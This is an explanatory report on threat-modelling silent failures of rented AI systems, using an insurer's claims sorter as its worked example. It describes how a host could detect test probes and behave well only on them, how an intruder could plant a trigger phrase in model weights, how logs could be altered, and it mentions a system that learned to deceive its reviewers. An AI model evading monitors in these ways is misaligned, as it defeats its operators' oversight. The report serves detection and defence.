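# Threat models for silent failures of deployed AI systems

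## What a silent failure is and why ordinary alarms miss it

A silent failure is a fault in a deployed AI system that harms the system's purpose while every signal its operator watches looks normal. Ordinary software usually fails noticeably, by crashing or returning an error. *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter on reliability in machine learning, contrasts this with a demand-forecasting model that keeps issuing forecasts after something goes wrong, even though they are now wildly inaccurate. Causes of silent failure include a change in the outside world, a swapped model, an unannounced change to instructions or filters, and deliberate tampering.

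*FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes an unusually clear case. Pandey and Singh were stress-testing a gateway, software that passes requests from an application to several companies' language models. When two processes handled the same conversation at once, each read the history, added a turn, called the model and wrote the history back, so the second write erased the turn the first had added. The model then answered from an incomplete history. Yet every request returned HTTP 200, the web server code for success, and response times, error rates and health checks all stayed normal. Pandey and Singh found the bug only because they happened to be running a benchmark that scores consistency over long conversations, and the scores dropped when traffic was heavy.

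A hypothetical insurer rents a language model to sort incoming claims into those to pay at once, those to pass to a claims handler, and those to refer to the fraud team. The insurer is the *operator*, the organisation that uses an AI system for a purpose and is responsible for its results. The *provider* develops the model and sells access to it. The insurer may buy access through a *host*, a company that runs and sells access to models made by others. A *monitor* is any procedure that measures something about the running system and alerts a person when the measurement leaves its expected range. The *detection delay* is the time from the start of a fault until someone who can act on it knows about it.

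Not every wrong answer is a fault. If the insurer tested the sorter before launch, measured how often it chose the wrong pile and accepted that error rate, the rate is part of the *reference state*, the written description of the system as the insurer tested and approved it. A rise above the accepted rate is a fault, and so is a kind of mistake that the tests never covered.

### The layers of a deployed system

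When the insurer's staff say "the model", they mean a stack of parts, most of which belong to someone else. At the bottom are the weights, the numbers produced by training that hold what the model has learned. The insurer selects the weights by name. Some names are *aliases*, which can point to new versions over time, while a *snapshot* names one fixed version. *Model substitution* occurs when a seller answers requests with a different model from the one it names and bills for.

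The next layer is numerical precision, which is how many binary digits the chips use to store and multiply those weights. Lower precision makes answers cheaper to produce and slightly different. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault on some of the chips that run its Claude models. They computed the probability of each next word in 16-bit numbers, but a compiler moved some steps to 32-bit to save time. Parts of the calculation could then give different answers about which word was most probable, and sometimes that word was dropped from consideration. A repair in August 2025 removed an older workaround, which exposed a second bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut occasionally returned completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

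The layer above the arithmetic is the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. The next layer is the safety filters, separate programs that block or alter requests and answers. These upper layers can change while everything beneath them stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of complaints to three changes that affected its coding tool and two other products but not the API, the direct programming interface to the same models. Customers using those products could therefore have had problems that API customers did not.

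A *hidden policy change* is an undisclosed change to prompts, filters, routing or default settings, whatever the motive. The router decides which server or model receives each request. On August 5, 2025, Anthropic mistakenly began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for very long inputs. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but the share grew after a routine load-balancing change on August 29 and reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Some users were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had handled a user's request, it was likely to handle the next one too.

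Retrieved documents are texts that the system looks up and gives to the model along with the request, such as the insurer's policy wordings. They can be out of date. They can also make a conclusion seem authoritative when they do not support it, a risk that *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls legitimacy laundering. Tools are programs the model can call, for instance to look up a customer or release a payment, so a misreading can change a record. The second silent bug that Pandey and Singh found was in this layer. A gateway lost track of which fragment of a streamed reply belonged to which tool call, and merged the contents of separate calls into one garbled instruction.

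The last place a silent failure can occur is the user interface. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) mentions a messaging app that collapsed messages longer than an undocumented limit of about 4,000 characters, so the reader saw only the top of a text that the system had written in full.

| Layer | Who can change it | Would the operator see the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider; a host that runs its own copy; an intruder | Only through an announcement. The model name in the reply is the seller's label, not proof |
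| Numerical precision | Provider or host, including through chip and compiler updates | Almost never |
| System prompt | Operator for its own; provider for the prompts inside packaged products | Its own changes, if it keeps a log. The provider's, only if the provider publishes them |
| Safety filters | Provider, host, or operator | Outright refusals, yes. A shifted threshold or a quiet rewrite, no |
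| Router | Provider, host or gateway company | Rarely |
| Retrieved documents | Operator's staff; outside publishers | Yes, if it records versions |
| Tools | Operator's engineers; tool vendors | A crash, yes. A field that changes its meaning, no |
| User interface | Operator; makers of the app or device | Only if someone looks at the screen the user looks at |

The table describes a rented model. An operator that runs open weights on its own machines controls more of what the table lists, but still depends on suppliers for chips, compilers and the weights. A renter who wants more evidence about the lower layers than the seller's label needs *attestation*, a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running.

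Evidence about these layers is uneven. Pandey and Singh have a category for changes in model behaviour, including unannounced rounding of the weights and routing to a smaller model, but they deliberately left it empty because they found no case that met their standard of proof. Such changes are hard to prove from outside, so the empty category is weak evidence of how often they happen.

Another cause, *drift*, falls outside the layers. The system stays the same, but its inputs change, or the relation between inputs and right answers changes. For example, a new style of fraud can cause a fraud detector built last year to make mistakes.

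### Why the dashboard stays green

Engineers who run large services often start from what Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* calls the four golden signals: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (how many fail) and saturation (how full the machines are). None of them measures whether the insurer's system put a claim in the right pile. *Monitoring Distributed Systems* does count a success code with the wrong content as an error, but notes that only end-to-end tests can catch it. Such a test is easy to write for a web page because the tester knows what the page should contain. To test the insurer's system, the tester would have to know the right pile for each claim, which the insurer may not learn for months, if ever.

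A silent failure often looks only slightly weird from outside, but an alarm sensitive enough to catch it may also go off too often. Google advises against alerting anyone merely because "something seems a bit weird", since people who receive too many alerts start to skim them and then miss the real one.

Ordinary alarms missed Anthropic's routing bug even though the company had full access to its own servers. It was already running benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and it tried changes on a small group first. Its evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The first complaints, in early August, looked like the usual ones, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The company opened an investigation about three weeks later because the user reports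 persisted. An operator faces the same difficulty with far less access, though it has the advantage of knowing its own task.

Kasneci and Kasneci add a reason that has more to do with people than instruments. Quiet failures resemble ordinary operation, so organisations get used to them, and after a long run of satisfactory answers people are less ready to check the next one. Their perspective piece doesn't estimate how common this is, but it is plausible that a claims handler at the insurer would check the sorter less carefully after agreeing with it for six months than in the first week.

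### Gray failure

Cloud-computing engineers had met a version of this problem years earlier. Huang, Guo and colleagues drew on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in *Gray Failure* (2017). The damaging faults there were often components that were still running but not working properly. They argue that the key feature of such faults is *differential observability*, meaning that the application using a system has problems while the system's own failure detector reports that the system is healthy.

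In one of their examples, a driver bug badly disrupted the network connection of some virtual machines, which are rented computers that exist as software on a larger physical one. The program monitoring them relied on heartbeats, short regular messages that mean "still running". The heartbeats kept arriving because they travelled by an internal path through the physical machine that bypassed the faulty connection. No repair began until a customer complained.

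Huang and colleagues define a gray failure as one in which at least one application detects that a system is unhealthy while the system's observer reports that it is healthy. If both detect trouble, the fault is an ordinary crash and someone will soon fix it. If only the observer does, it is either a useful early warning or a false alarm. The remedy is therefore to measure something closer to how the system performs for the application, often by sending the live system a test request, called a *probe*, to see whether its behaviour has changed. Huang and colleagues warn that too much probing can further burden a system already struggling.

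The idea of gray failure only partly carries over to AI systems, because it requires that some application notices the problem. When the sorter sends an honest claim to the fraud team, the investigator receives it with a fluent reason attached and may notice nothing wrong. Huang and colleagues would not count this as a failure, since neither side observes a problem. That is reasonable for a storage service, because an application will find out if its data does not arrive, but it is wrong for a system that produces judgements, where the failures nobody notices may well be the worst ones. Wu, who studied 22 silent incidents in one agent system, uses the term "fail-plausible" for the extreme form, in which the model turns an internal error into a convincing false report.

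Gray failures in the cloud, such as a slow memory leak, tend to worsen until the system goes down and the detector registers the problem. A missorted claim, by contrast, puts no strain on any machine, so the fault may stay hidden indefinitely unless something else exposes it.

### Evaluation blindness

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, offers a definition that does not depend on anyone noticing. Let $s$ be the state the system is in, and let $\mathcal{M} = \{M_1, \dots, M_n\}$ be the set of measurements the operator has in place. Each $M_i$ has a reference distribution $\mathcal{D}_{ok}^{M_i}$, the range of values it gives when the system is healthy. Then

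$$\delta(s, \mathcal{M}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M_i(s) \notin \mathcal{D}_{ok}^{M_i} \text{ for at least one } M_i \in \mathcal{M} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$\delta$ is 1 if at least one measurement looks abnormal and 0 otherwise. A failing system shows evaluation blindness when $\delta(s, \mathcal{M}) = 0$.

Suppose the insurer measures latency, error rate and the share of claims in each pile. A fault sends some honest claims to the fraud team and an equal number of fraudulent ones to immediate payment. None of these measurements changes, so $\delta = 0$. If the insurer also tested the system every morning on a fixed set of old claims whose correct pile it already knew, it would see the wrong answers and $\delta$ would become 1.

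Bajaj calls this *incidental* blindness, meaning that a usable monitor exists but nobody installed it. Formally, $\delta(s, \mathcal{M}) = 0$ but $\delta(s, \mathcal{M}^*) = 1$, where $\mathcal{M}^*$ is the set of all measurements that the system's observable signals would allow. Blindness is *structural* when $\delta(s, \mathcal{M}^*) = 0$ as well, so that no available signal distinguishes failure from normal operation. For example, if the sorter goes wrong only on claims from a new type of battery fire, and investigators need a year to settle those claims, nothing the insurer can record today will show whether it sorted them correctly. Incidental blindness calls for a known monitor, while structural blindness calls for a new kind of evidence, such as having experts examine a sample of battery claims before they are settled.

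The line between incidental and structural blindness is less sharp than the notation suggests. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a widely used language model that runs on the user's own device and found that its confident errors looked just like its confident correct answers. No easily computed signal from a single answer told them apart, but asking the same question many times and comparing the answers did. That model's users are incidentally blind if a monitor that multiplies the computation for every question counts as available, and structurally blind otherwise. Bajaj's main example is also hard to classify. A bug in a public training library left every training curve looking healthy, and Bajaj classes it as structural because no measurement made during training could have revealed it. But a contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification, which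 anyone could have done.

The formula also omits that detection is a matter of degree. Real measurements are noisy, so a value is seldom clearly inside or outside the healthy range. In practice, a monitor's usefulness depends on its *power*, the probability that it flags a fault that is present, and its *false-alarm rate*, the probability that it flags a system that has no fault. A monitor with a power of 5% is inadequate, even if it occasionally gives $\delta = 1$.

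Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company postmortems and the press, and labelled 19 of them (53%) silent, meaning that no alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The dataset also includes 14 composite cases that Bajaj assembled from anonymised company experience and rightly left out of the percentage.

The figure deserves less weight than its precision suggests. One author chose and labelled the incidents. A second engineer independently labelled 20 of them and agreed every time, but that check covered only the class of failure, not whether it was silent. Five of the 19 silent cases are failures of evaluation, a class that Bajaj treats as silent by definition; without that class, the count is 14 of 31, or 45%. The sources also include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, which is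 accounting software and not AI in the usual sense. The sample is also skewed in both directions. Loud failures that engineers fix within the hour seldom reach a court, which inflates the silent share, while silent failures that nobody has found are missing from the data, which lowers it. The count therefore supports the claim that silent failures make up a large part of the serious incidents on public record, but it does not give the insurer a probability.

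### Why the threat model comes first

A threat model is a written account of what a system must get right, which accidents or people could make it go wrong, what each can change, and what evidence would reveal the change. Security engineers use the term mainly for attackers, but a threat model for silent failures also has to cover careless colleagues, suppliers and the weather.

The threat model has to exist before anyone buys monitors because $\delta$ depends on both the set of monitors and the failing state. A set of monitors can't be judged until someone names the failing state it should detect. Suppose the insurer instead starts by buying a product that compares this month's claims with last month's. That product may well detect a hailstorm, but during a routing fault like Anthropic's it would show a green light, since the incoming claims have not changed. If the insurer then stopped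 checking by hand, it would be worse off than with no product.

The size of the fault matters as much as its kind. Suppose the insurer sends 200 old claims through the live system each day, and its requests are misrouted at the average rate. A fault that misroutes 16% of requests will affect about 32 of those claims. A fault that misroutes 0.8% will affect one or two, and the wrong server may still sort those correctly. Whether 200 claims are enough therefore depends on which of the two faults the insurer needs to catch, and how soon. Once the insurer has written that down, it can ask a vendor whether the product would catch that fault. It can also check for itself by introducing a fault on purpose, called a *planted fault*, to see whether the monitor reports it.

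## How to write the threat model

The insurer's threat model starts from figures invented for illustration. The insurer receives 2,000 claims a day and sends each one to an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for download. A host runs the model, and the insurer calls it by an alias. Each day staff pick 100 claims at random and work out by hand which pile each belonged in. Each result arrives 30 days later because staff have to wait for documents and assessors' reports.

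Before launch, the insurer found that the sorter put 5% of claims in the wrong pile, and accepted that rate. A missorted claim costs €200 on average in investigators' time, mistaken payments and complaints. Each extra percentage point of error adds 20 missorted claims a day, at a daily cost of €4,000.

Writing the threat model takes seven steps. A claims manager, an engineer and whoever manages the contract with the host should do it together, since none of them is likely to know enough for every step.

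### Step 1: Write the reference state and the statements that must stay true

The reference state covers everything that could later change. For the insurer, that includes the alias and the version it pointed to on the day of the test, the numerical precision, the prompt, the filters, the edition of the policy wordings, the mix of claims, and the error rate for each type of claim. If the host won't disclose an item, the insurer writes "unknown".

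An alias needs particular care because the model behind it can change. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites Google's policy of automatically moving a Gemini alias to each new stable version, and notes that DeepSeek's name deepseek-chat has referred to several successive versions. A fixed name helps only partly. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) covers changes behind a single dated model name, where the provider considers the model the same but its configuration may differ from the one a customer evaluated.

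An old test result can therefore stop applying without any sign, as *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out about fairness audits of rented models. The insurer should date its reference state and keep the test claims so that it can repeat the test.

The team then writes down what must stay true, in statements that evidence could contradict. "The sorter works well" is too vague, but "at most 5% of claims go to the wrong pile" and "no claim above €10,000 goes to immediate payment" are usable. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends starting with what needs protecting and what the system must never do, and considering attacks afterwards. It warns that teams often under-protect abstract things such as correctness.

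### Step 2: Mark who controls each layer

Security engineers usually begin with a data flow diagram, which shows the people and programs in a system, with arrows for the data that passes between them. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) adds dashed lines wherever the right to change or stop something passes from one party to another. In the insurer's diagram, the most important dashed line runs between its own machines and the host's. The prompt, policy wordings, tools and screens are on the insurer's side, while the working copy of the weights, the precision, the router and the host's filters are on the other. The model's developer published the weights but has no control over the host's copy.

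The drawing has to show the system as it actually runs. Microsoft observes that AI systems tend to fail in the gaps between components, where design documents are least reliable. For example, the insurer's design document might show one host even though an engineer has since added a gateway that sends overflow traffic to a second host.

### Step 3: List failures by cause

The causes to consider are changes in the world, mistakes, commercial incentives and attacks, any of which could produce the same symptom. If too many honest claims reach the fraud team, repair prices may have risen, an engineer at the host may have set a filter wrongly, the host may have moved to a cheaper model, or an intruder may have altered the weights. The insurer needs a separate row for each cause, rather than one row for the symptom, because the causes differ in who can fix them and whether anyone is trying to hide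 them.

Other writers use "drift" more broadly than this report defines it, which can put a failure in the wrong row. *Auditing a Moving Target* uses "version drift" for a provider changing how it delivers a model and "product drift" for a provider replacing or removing the model. An undisclosed change in delivery is a hidden policy change. Replacing the model is substitution only if the seller keeps naming and billing for the old one. If the host's terms allow the alias to move to a newer model, the move isn't substitution, and the insurer should list it as a hidden policy change if it was unannounced.

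### Step 4: Name the signal, who holds it and when it arrives

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 14 categories of threat with the records that would reveal each. For an outdated document index, the records include its version and the date of its last refresh. For a tampered model, they include a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the model file. The hash changes if anyone alters the file, so whoever loads the model compares it with a trusted value before loading.

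This pairing is a good template, but it needs a column for who holds the record. The insurer never loads the model, so only the host can compute the hash of the file in use. A row that reads "check the hash" would look complete but be useless until the host agreed to supply the hash and the insurer had some reason to believe it.

The arrival time also needs care, because one result is rarely enough to reveal a fault. Suppose a fault raises the error rate from 5% to 8%. The hand checks show nothing for 30 days. In the following week, 700 results come in with about 56 errors instead of the usual 35. Chance alone seldom moves a week's count by more than 12, so the insurer can be fairly confident that there is a fault about 37 days after it began.

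### Step 5: State what the party behind the failure knows about the monitors

A rise in repair prices or a wrongly set filter can cause a failure without anyone trying to hide it. But a host that secretly uses a cheaper model has a reason to hide it, and it sees every request. If the insurer sends the same 200 old claims at six every morning, the host could learn to recognise them and use the right model only for those. The threat model can record, without accusing the host, that the morning test would detect the host's mistakes but might not detect deceit.

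Some parties can also interfere with the monitor. Ditz and colleagues include bribing and coercing the people who oversee an AI system, and altering log files to hide forbidden operations. At the insurer, a checker could similarly tell a fraud ring which claims staff have picked to check, or change the results.

### Step 6: Estimate the harm per day while undetected

For faults that add ordinary sorting errors, the daily harm $H$ is

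$$H = N \times \Delta e \times c,$$

where $N$ is the number of claims per day, $\Delta e$ is the rise in the error rate and $c$ is the average cost of an error. A rise from 5% to 8% gives $2{,}000 \times 0.03 = 60$ extra wrong claims, or €12,000 a day. Over the 37 days before the hand checks reveal it, the fault costs €444,000. The same daily figure later helps to decide how often to run each test. The formula is too crude for fraud, where a few errors can be very expensive, so the insurer should estimate those separately.

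Risk managers traditionally multiply harm by likelihood. Microsoft advises against this for very large systems, because a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day worldwide. That argument is weaker for the insurer, where such a behaviour would occur about once in 500 days. A better reason to be wary of likelihoods here is that people estimate them from past incidents that somebody noticed, so the estimates tend to be too low for the failures that are hardest to see.

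The same problem affects Bajaj's proposed *failure budget*, which sets a maximum number of failures per 1,000 requests and gives severe failures more weight. Bajaj suggests a limit of 1 for critical decisions and 5 for customer-facing uses, including help with claims. But only observed failures count, so silent failures use none of the budget. Bajaj's example also says that a credit system with 5 weighted failures in 100,000 requests has used 50% of its budget, but the formula gives 5%.

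### Step 7: Record what the threat model leaves out

A list built from published incidents omits failures that are still silent, as Wu also acknowledges. The insurer should record this gap, along with what it has decided to exclude from the threat model and why. It might exclude faults that last less than a day because catching them would cost too much, and errors by the hand checkers because it has no better way to determine the right pile.

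The record also needs a review date, because catalogues of known attacks change. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has moved to monthly releases, and that one project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. A new host, a new type of policy or a changed alias should prompt an earlier review.

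### Five reasons a failure stays hidden

In steps 4 and 5, the insurer will often find that it can't detect a failure in time. Five reasons are common, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Sometimes the right answer arrives late. Checking 1,000 claims a day instead of 100 would not produce the first result any sooner, because the documents would still take 30 days to arrive. The insurer needs earlier evidence, even if it is less reliable. A senior handler could give a provisional verdict on a few claims the same day, or an analyst could compare the mix of incoming claims with the mix in the reference state.

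Sometimes the change is made on someone else's machines. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a measurement in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. The code may not have become worse, since a change in formatting could stop it from running unedited, but customers' programs would have broken either way. If the insurer got the right answers sooner, it would know that something was wrong, but not what the host had changed. To find that out, it needs probes, a contractual right to be notified of changes, or technical proof of what is running.

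*AI Model Version Pinning*, published by FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends that customers choose a fixed version and stay on it until they decide to move. Pinning prevents surprise upgrades, but the host can still change filters or numerical precision without changing the version name. A stronger form of pinning uses an identifier computed from the deployment itself, but only one host in the *Silent Updates* sample offered this.

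Averages can also hide a failure. Suppose electric cars make up 3% of claims, and a doubling in the price of battery parts makes honest repair bills look padded. The error rate on those claims rises from 5% to 45%, but the overall rate rises only to 6.2%. In a week of 700 hand checks, the insurer would expect 43 errors instead of 35, which is within normal variation. Among the 21 electric-car claims in that sample, it would expect nine errors instead of one. The insurer can make this failure easier to spot by splitting the results by type of claim and checking extra claims of the rarer types.

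Other properties can also change while accuracy stays stable. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. An operator that cares about diversity has to measure it separately.

A monitor may share the fault it should detect. FINOS's catalogue entry *Silent model version, prompt, and deployment drift* lists five controls, including a language model that judges the system's outputs. If the insurer rents its judge from the same host and under the same alias as its sorter, one change can affect both, and the judge may approve the sorter's new mistakes. Bajaj makes a similar point about the Post Office's Horizon system, where auditors treated the system's own output as the truth and more than 700 sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution.

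People can also share a fault. In *Threat hunters think about AI risk differently*, McNamara describes medical teams so used to AI recommendations that "the recommendation becomes the decision". More checks of the same kind won't help in these cases. The insurer needs an independent check, such as a judge from another supplier, or staff who choose a pile before they see the sorter's choice.

Finally, someone may be concealing the failure. An independent judge doesn't help if the host recognises test claims and handles them correctly. The insurer then needs tests that look like ordinary traffic and arrive at unpredictable times, or evidence that the host can't forge. Substitution combines concealment with a change on someone else's machines, so it calls for the remedies for both.

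### The insurer's table

For the insurer, the steps give one row for each of the four main kinds of failure. The harm figures are assumptions that the insurer would replace with its own estimates.

| Failure and cause | Signal that would differ | Who holds it, and when it arrives | What the party knows about the monitors | Harm per day | Why it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drift.** Battery parts double in price, so honest electric-car bills look padded | More errors among electric-car claims | Insurer, from hand checks; about 37 days | Nobody is behind it | 24 wrong claims, €4,800 | Late answers; averages |
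| **Hidden policy change.** The host tightens a safety filter without notice, which disrupts injury claims | New answers to old claims whose right pile is known | Insurer; same day, if it sends them daily | The host's engineers don't know about the tests and aren't hiding anything | 60 wrong claims, €12,000 | Host's machines |
| **Substitution.** The host saves money by secretly running a smaller model | Answers that differ from those of the published weights, run by the insurer itself | Insurer; within days | The host sees every request and could recognise repeated tests | 40 wrong claims, €8,000 | Host's machines; concealment |
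| **Tampering.** An intruder alters the host's copy of the weights so that claims with a certain phrase get immediate payment | A changed hash; paid claims that share an odd phrase | Host, at once if it checks; insurer, after 30 days or more | The intruder may know about the hand checks, but not which claims staff will pick | 5 false claims at €3,000 each, €15,000 | Host's machines; averages; concealment |

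Tampering does the most harm per day in this table but barely changes the error rate. Five claims out of 2,000 add a quarter of a percentage point, and the hand checks include only about one of them every four days. If the insurer watched only the overall error rate, it would probably miss the tampering.

A badly written row might read: "The model may degrade. Likelihood: medium. Mitigation: monitor performance." It gives no cause, so nobody knows whom to call. It also leaves out how much degradation matters, what to measure and how soon the measurement would be available, so almost any monitoring product would seem to cover it.

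To repair the row, the insurer chooses one cause, such as the host tightening a filter without notice, and specifies the size of the failure, a rise in errors from 5% to 8%. As the signal, it uses the sorter's answers each morning to 200 old claims whose correct pile is known, and it assigns an analyst to read them that day. It also notes that the host's engineers have no reason to evade the test and that each day of delay costs €12,000. The result is the table's second row. An engineer could now use this row to plant a fault, by adding a filter that disrupts injury claims, and see whether the analyst notices.

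### What the established methods cover

An insurer that already uses a risk analysis method can extend it instead of starting over. The main methods cover different parts of the problem.

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of attack: spoofing (assuming a false identity), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that the records can't prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An intruder who alters the weights clearly fits under tampering, and a host that passes off one model as another fits loosely under spoofing. Ditz and colleagues, who apply STRIDE to human oversight, note that tampering can go undetected and leave overseers with a false understanding of how the system works. STRIDE has no category for causes that involve no attacker, such as a price rise or a careless filter setting.

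*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) reports that approaches of this kind need considerable manual effort and expert knowledge. *CORTEX* (2025) notes that STRIDE-AI, an extension for machine learning, has no severity scores, so the insurer could not use it to decide which row to deal with first.

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, suits silent failures better because it accepts any cause. As *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out the procedure, engineers list a system's functions, the ways each could fail, and the causes and effects. They then score severity ($S$), occurrence ($O$) and difficulty of detection ($D$), and multiply the scores into a risk priority number:

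$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D.$$

Failures that are harder to detect rank higher. On the scale Johnson gives, a detection score of 10 means that the design control doesn't detect the failure or its cause, or that no control exists.

That scale often rates detection before a product ships. AIAG (2020), a car-industry association, issued corrections to its FMEA handbook that base one design rating on how well proven a test is and whether it happens early enough to allow changes before production. The insurer needs a scale for a system already in use. Accendo Reliability (2018) gives one that puts planned online tests in the middle and assigns 10 to a failure that is "not detectable in-service".

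A single detection score combines problems that need different remedies. A 10 could mean that the answer arrives late, that the host holds the evidence or that someone is hiding the fault. Multiplying the scores loses more information. A conspicuous fault with severity 10, occurrence 4 and detection 5 has the same priority number, 200, as a silent fault with severity 5, occurrence 4 and detection 10, although the silent fault needs a new monitor more. The method also doesn't account for an opponent who changes behaviour in response to a test.

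Recent versions of FMEA for AI fix some of this. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that learned in training to deceive its reviewers, a failure that ranks higher because it is nearly impossible to detect. The higher score justifies spending money but doesn't indicate what to measure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) is more useful here because it links each failure to typical causes, observable signals and controls, and includes organisational weaknesses such as poor change control.

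*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) scores severity, probability and exposure, and uses failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to rank failures that monitors have already found. That is sensible for prioritizing alerts, but it leaves out silent failures because they don't trigger alerts.

Microsoft's guidance covers accidents as well as attacks and calls for an explicit response plan for every threat. But it mentions drift only in passing and doesn't discuss changes by a provider or right answers that arrive late. It first recommends mapping where untrusted data enters the system. A new model behind an alias doesn't enter as data, so the insurer could complete the map without noticing the alias.

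The FINOS catalogue entry, by contrast, describes providers that silently retrain models, change their prompts or alter default settings, which is very close to the insurer's hidden policy change. FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning* also lists hidden system prompts and changes in precision, and warns against relying entirely on the provider's own evaluation. The catalogue entry doesn't specify a signal, a detection time or a cost, so the insurer can use it to fill in only the cause and some possible controls for one row.

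MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is the most detailed source for the tampering row. According to its Impact category, business processes "can look fine" after an attacker has altered them. MITRE D3FEND's *Manipulate AI Model* describes the ATLAS technique of changing a model's weights to alter its behaviour. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes another, in which an attacker publishes a legitimate component, waits for people to adopt it and then releases a malicious update. Operators that automatically accept new versions are exposed to this attack.

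ATLAS defines all 16 of its tactics by what an adversary is trying to do, so it doesn't cover drift or honest mistakes, and it fits poorly with a host that cuts costs. *CORTEX* also reports the criticism that ATLAS catalogues threats without ranking them by impact.

The insurer would do best to start with an FMEA worksheet, because it can hold every cause of failure. The insurer should replace the detection score with separate columns for the signal that reveals the failure, who holds that signal and when it arrives. It should also add a column for what the party behind the failure knows. ATLAS can then supply attacks for the tampering row, and FINOS can supply changes that a host might make.

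## Drift when the right answers arrive late

Drift is the only threat in the insurer's table that doesn't come from another party, so neither a contract nor a hash will reveal it. The insurer has to find it in its own claims, and it learns the correct pile for each claim 30 days late.

Let $X$ be everything the sorter receives about a claim and $Y$ the pile where the claim belongs. Then $P(X)$ is the mix of incoming claims, and $P(Y|X)$ is how often a claim that looks a certain way belongs in each pile. A hailstorm changes $P(X)$ because many more people claim for dented roofs, but a dented-roof claim still belongs in the same pile as before. This is *covariate drift*, and it raises the error rate only if the sorter handles hail claims worse than its usual claims.

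Suppose a chain of previously honest garages starts billing for repairs it never makes. Its invoices list the same parts at the same prices and arrive in the same numbers, so $P(X)$ stays fixed. But its claims, which used to qualify for immediate payment, should now go to the fraud team, so $P(Y|X)$ has changed, which is called *concept drift*. If 60 of the 2,000 daily claims come from this chain, the error rate rises from 5% to about 8%, which costs €12,000 a day under the threat model's assumptions.

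Many real changes combine more than one kind of drift. When battery parts double in price, large repair bills become both more common and weaker evidence of padding. Statisticians also distinguish *prior probability shift*, a change in $P(Y)$. For example, fraud might become more common while fraudulent and honest claims each look the same as before.

### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

A *label* is the right answer for a particular case. A monitor without labels has only the claims and the sorter's choices, which are pairs $(X, f(X))$, where $f$ is the sorter. When the garages start cheating, the claims have the same distribution as before and the sorter has not changed, so the pairs have the same distribution too. Any calculation on those pairs therefore raises an alarm equally often with and without the fault:

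$$\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{fault}) = \Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no fault}).$$

The monitor's power equals its false-alarm rate. If the insurer sets that rate at 5% a month, the monitor will go off in 5% of honest months and 5% of fraudulent ones, so an alarm is no evidence of fraud. More of the same data won't help, and neither will a second model that reads the same claims, unless it has learned something since the fraud began. The insurer can detect the fraud only by collecting new information. For example, if it recorded how many parts each garage bought from suppliers, the cheating would show up as a change in the inputs.

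In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that nobody can work out a classifier's accuracy on new data without assuming what kind of shift occurred, even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs. They also showed that a method that is right under one assumption can be wrong under another.

A simplified sorter shows why. It refers every claim without a receipt to the fraud team and pays the rest. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 are fraudulent, and 80 of those have no receipt. Of the 900 honest claims, 90 have no receipt. The sorter therefore pays 20 fraudulent claims and refers 90 honest ones, an error rate of 11%. The next month, the share of claims without a receipt rises from 17% to 24%. If customers have become careless with receipts, but the probability of fraud with or without a receipt,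 $P(Y|X)$, is unchanged, the error rate is now 14.5%. If fraud has doubled, but fraudulent and honest claims are each as likely to lack a receipt as before, the error rate is 12%. The sorter's inputs and outputs are identical in both cases.

### Tools that need no labels

Banks often use the *population stability index*, or PSI, to measure how far their customers have moved from those on whom they built a credit-scoring model. An analyst divides a quantity into bands and compares the share of cases in each band now, $P_j$, with the share in the reference period, $q_j$:

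$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (P_j - q_j)\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}.$$

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) notes that such rules are hard to justify statistically. The usual alternative is a significance test, but with samples as large as those banks hold, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

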